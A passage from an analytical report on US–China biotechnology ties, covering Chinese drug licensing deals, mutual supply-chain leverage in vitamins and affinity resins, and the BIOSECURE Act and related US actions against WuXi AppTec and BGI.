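Trade in medicines doesn't always work that way. Western drug companies increasingly buy the rights to Chinese discoveries. Chinese firms received more than $2.5 billion in initial payments for these rights in the first eleven months of 2024, and the total has grown every year since 2018, according to estimates that Brown and Groenewegen-Lau cite. Some of the drugs, including the cancer treatment Fruzaqla, have already reached Western patients. Chinese firms need these deals because they earn little from drugs at home. The government typically cuts the price of a new drug by half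 or more before public insurance will cover it. In 2023 China accounted for only 7.5 percent of world drug sales, compared with 53 percent for the United States and Canada.

The Americans who gain aren't always the ones who lose. A large drug company can profit from a cheap Chinese discovery while a small American firm with a similar drug loses its buyer. NSCEB adds that many American companies now run their first human trials in China, so some of the work and experience moves there too. The payments don't show how often a Chinese drug replaces an American one or how often it treats patients who would otherwise have gone untreated, so it is wrong to treat every Chinese success as an American loss, though small American firms could be harmed.

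American policy has begun to distinguish between types of biotechnology deals. In October 2026, the Treasury Department proposed to screen or prohibit certain transactions with Chinese life sciences companies (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026, *New scrutiny for China biotech deals*). The proposal would exempt drug licensing (Liu, 2026, *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*). Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, had introduced a separate bill on biotechnology investment in August (Bergeson, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”*).

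### Can either country use dependence as leverage?

The usual fear is that China could withhold medicines during a dispute. NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) illustrates this with a fictional story in which China cuts off a drug. A story can show that a cutoff is possible, but not how likely it is or what the United States could do in return.

Fluegel says a product gives its seller immediate leverage if customers need it constantly, few companies make it, and substitutes are hard to find. China's vitamins and amino acids meet these conditions. China is the only country that makes all the main commercial vitamins, and biomanufacturers feed many of these vitamins and amino acids to their cells.

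The United States and its partners have similar leverage in affinity resins, materials that pick out one molecule from a mixture. Drug makers use them to purify antibodies and other expensive medicines. Chinese suppliers can replace only some of the imports, and a manufacturer that changes its process may need expensive new approval from regulators. Laboratory instruments, also mostly Western, give less leverage because a laboratory can keep using its machines while it looks for another supplier.

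Since each side could hurt the other, both have a reason not to start. But the balance may not last, because China is paying its companies to replace foreign resins and equipment. Many of the Western suppliers are German or Japanese, so Washington can't use the leverage without its allies. A ban on resins could also hurt American patients, because Chinese contractors make drugs for Western companies.

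Separating the two industries would be expensive. In a May 2024 survey that Brown and Groenewegen-Lau cite, 79 percent of 124 American biotechnology firms worked with manufacturers based in China. That figure doesn't measure how hard the ties would be to cut, because it counts a firm with one small contract the same as a firm that depends entirely on China. Supporters of separation can fairly answer that the cost will only grow if companies keep adding contracts. That supports starting early with the few products that are hardest to replace, but it gives little reason to cut all ties.

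### The BIOSECURE Act

Congress enacted the BIOSECURE Act in December 2025 as part of the annual defense authorization law. It bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern" and restricts federal contracts and grants for work that uses them. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIOSECURE Act enacted to restrict U.S. transactions with "companies of concern"*, the law doesn't cover Medicare and Medicaid reimbursement. A drug company can therefore use a listed Chinese supplier and still sell the medicine through those programs, so the law is much narrower than a ban on Chinese biotechnology.

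The final law names no companies, though an earlier version of the bill named five, including BGI and the contract manufacturer WuXi AppTec. According to Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026), one way a company can come under the law is by working in biotechnology and appearing on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Office of Management and Budget can also designate companies itself. The National Law Review summarizes the criteria for this as foreign adversary control or influence and risk to national security.

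The main restrictions were not yet in force in early December 2026. The budget office had until December 18 to publish its first list. Fox Rothschild's *New BIOSECURE Act Targets Foreign-Linked Biotech* gives the remaining steps: 180 days for guidance, up to a year to revise the federal purchasing rules, and another 60 to 90 days before the restrictions apply. If officials use all the time allowed, the first bans will begin in August 2028. Most existing contracts then get five more years, but those with companies already on the Pentagon list do not.

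WuXi AppTec's case shows how uncertain the list is. The Pentagon put the company on its list of Chinese military companies on June 8, 2026, and the company called the decision "mistaken and baseless" (Serebrov, *Wuxi Apptec insists it's 'not a Chinese military company'*). Analysts didn't expect the listing to slow the growing collaboration between Western drug makers and Chinese firms (Julie Zhang, *Chinese pharmaceutical firms' cost advantages trump Pentagon blacklist*, 2026). WuXi AppTec sued and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. In November the Pentagon removed it from the military list (Yicai Global, *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From 'Chinese Military Company' List*, 2026). The Pentagon kept the right to add it again, and the budget office could still designate it separately.

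In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned imports from three BGI companies over alleged ties to forced labor in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. The Select Committee on the CCP announced the ban in *DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies* (2026). An opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily, *Washington weaponizing blacklist by targeting biotech* (2026), denied the allegations, called the ban an attempt to exclude commercial rivals, and said it would harm scientific cooperation. The ban may well help American competitors, but that doesn't affect whether the allegations are true. If they are, the United States has a reason to refuse the goods even where doing so makes its own research more expensive.
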